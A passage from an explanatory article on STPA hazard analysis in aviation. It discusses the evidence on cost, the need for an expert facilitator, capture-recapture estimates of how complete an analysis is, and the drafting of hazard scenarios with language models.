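Companies have reported smaller benefits. Thomas and Van Houdt list 60 published uses of STPA in aviation, and several mention cost or speed. The defence company L3Harris reported finding relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques. Xmobots, which makes drones, reported lower overall development costs. The list gives no hours or budgets for either company, so readers can't tell from it what they measured.

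The list is also a selection of favourable cases, because a company has little reason to give a conference talk about an STPA that wasted its time. Some of the method's best results may be missing too. Regulators in the FAA project pointed out that companies have little reason to disclose new dangers that STPA reveals, since this could delay certification.

The *STPA Primer*, an older guide to the method, gives a plausible reason why STPA could take less work than FMEA on a complex system. An STPA team starts with a few hazards instead of every component, and can stop looking for deeper causes of a scenario once it has an effective remedy. Sulaman and colleagues found no difference in time, but their system was small. Montes took six times as long with STPA as the students who planned the same flight test.

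The engine case suggests that fixing problems earlier could save money. Rolls-Royce had to change a design that had been flying for two years, which must have cost more than changing a requirement on paper, but its account doesn't say what those changes cost. A project could measure the saving by recording, for each finding, the hours needed to fix it now and the engineers' estimate of the hours needed at the next stage. The estimates would be rough, but better than repeating a percentage from 1984.

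### Does the team need an expert?

Thomas and Van Houdt write that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator to guide the analysis and check that it follows the method. The role usually requires years of experience on large projects. They recommend that the FAA train a few of its own staff as facilitators, partly so that the agency can judge the analyses manufacturers submit. L3Harris also found it difficult to train people without expert instructors.

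This is a large cost for a small company designing its first drone. Some groups have managed with less. The Dutch flight testers produced useful checklists after 10 to 15 hours of study, but they deleted a UCA that the rules required them to keep. An expert would probably have caught the error in an afternoon's review, so a review like that may be a reasonable compromise for a team that can't afford a facilitator throughout.

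The need for an expert also makes claims about STPA harder to test. If a team finds nothing new, supporters can say the team lacked a good facilitator. Researchers should therefore decide before a comparison how much training each team needs, and accept the result even if a team with that training does badly. They should also give the FMEA team a leader as experienced as the STPA team's.

Sulaman and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different results with any hazard analysis, because people have to use judgement throughout. In one test of consistency, other groups gave the Rolls-Royce system to practitioners with standard STPA training. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the practitioners consistently identified the known flaws, including the catastrophic one. This is encouraging, although the summary omits how many practitioners took part and how much their other findings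 varied.

### Knowing when the analysis is complete

No test can show that an STPA has found everything. A computer can only combine the conditions that people give it, as with the air taxi's table. Expert review is even less thorough. The *STPA Primer* reports that applying the formal procedure to older tables of UCAs, which experts had reviewed, "invariably found missing entries".

The later search for causes has no such procedure for listing every possibility. It also takes the most thought and experience, and the *STPA Primer* reports that some teams stop before they reach it.

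Kip Johnson, who developed STPA-Coordination, compared it with a functional hazard assessment of an uncrewed aircraft. The assessment found only about a quarter of the known scenarios. It did not cover five of nine types of unsafe coordination, which contained about 45% of the scenarios, and it missed 55% of the scenarios in the other four types. But the nine types come from STPA-Coordination, and STPA had found the scenarios that the assessment missed. The calculation leaves out scenarios that neither method found, so its percentages can make an analysis look more complete than it is.

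Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two independent hazard analyses allow the same rough calculation:

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

In the collision-avoidance study, STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 19, counting each of the broader STPA hazards once. Eleven hazards were found by both methods, which gives an estimated total of 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38. Since the two lists contain 30 different hazards, about eight might remain undiscovered.

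This number is only a warning that the lists are probably incomplete. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that finding it with one method doesn't affect the chance of finding it with the other. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, while methods that cover different kinds of hazards overlap less, which makes it too high. Neither analyst considered why a driver might make a mistake, so the estimate can't include that group of hazards.

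As with STPA, a team can't prove that an FMEA or a fault tree is complete. A team that needs more confidence can have a second group analyse part of the system separately, then look at what the first group missed. If the missed scenarios all involve the operator, for example, the team can spend its remaining time on the operator's role.

### Drafting an analysis with a language model

In 2016, Abrecht and colleagues wrote that software could generate the possible UCAs but could not yet generate the scenarios behind them. Language models can now draft these scenarios, as one did for Carlucci and colleagues' study of AI coding agents.

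This only partly answers the objection about effort, because people still have to check the drafts. At six minutes each, the 250 or so scenarios in that study would take about 25 hours to review. Reviewers also need enough expertise to notice when a plausible-sounding scenario is physically impossible or a dull one describes a real flaw. A small company without a facilitator could easily produce a long, well-formatted analysis that none of its staff can judge.

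Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how many valid scenarios their model missed. Researchers could use the engine case to test for missed scenarios by giving a model the control structure of the thrust-control software and checking whether it generates the scenario in which a fast lever movement makes a healthy engine look stuck. However, accounts of the case are public and may be in the model's training data. A company with unpublished incidents could run a fairer test by giving a model and a human team only the design documents from before the incidents.

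The overlap between two runs of the same model is also a poor measure of completeness, because both runs have the same blind spots. If each run produces 100 scenarios and they share 90, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 111, which suggests that the two runs together missed only one. But both could still have missed the scenario in which the crew acknowledged the generator caution before there was any ice.
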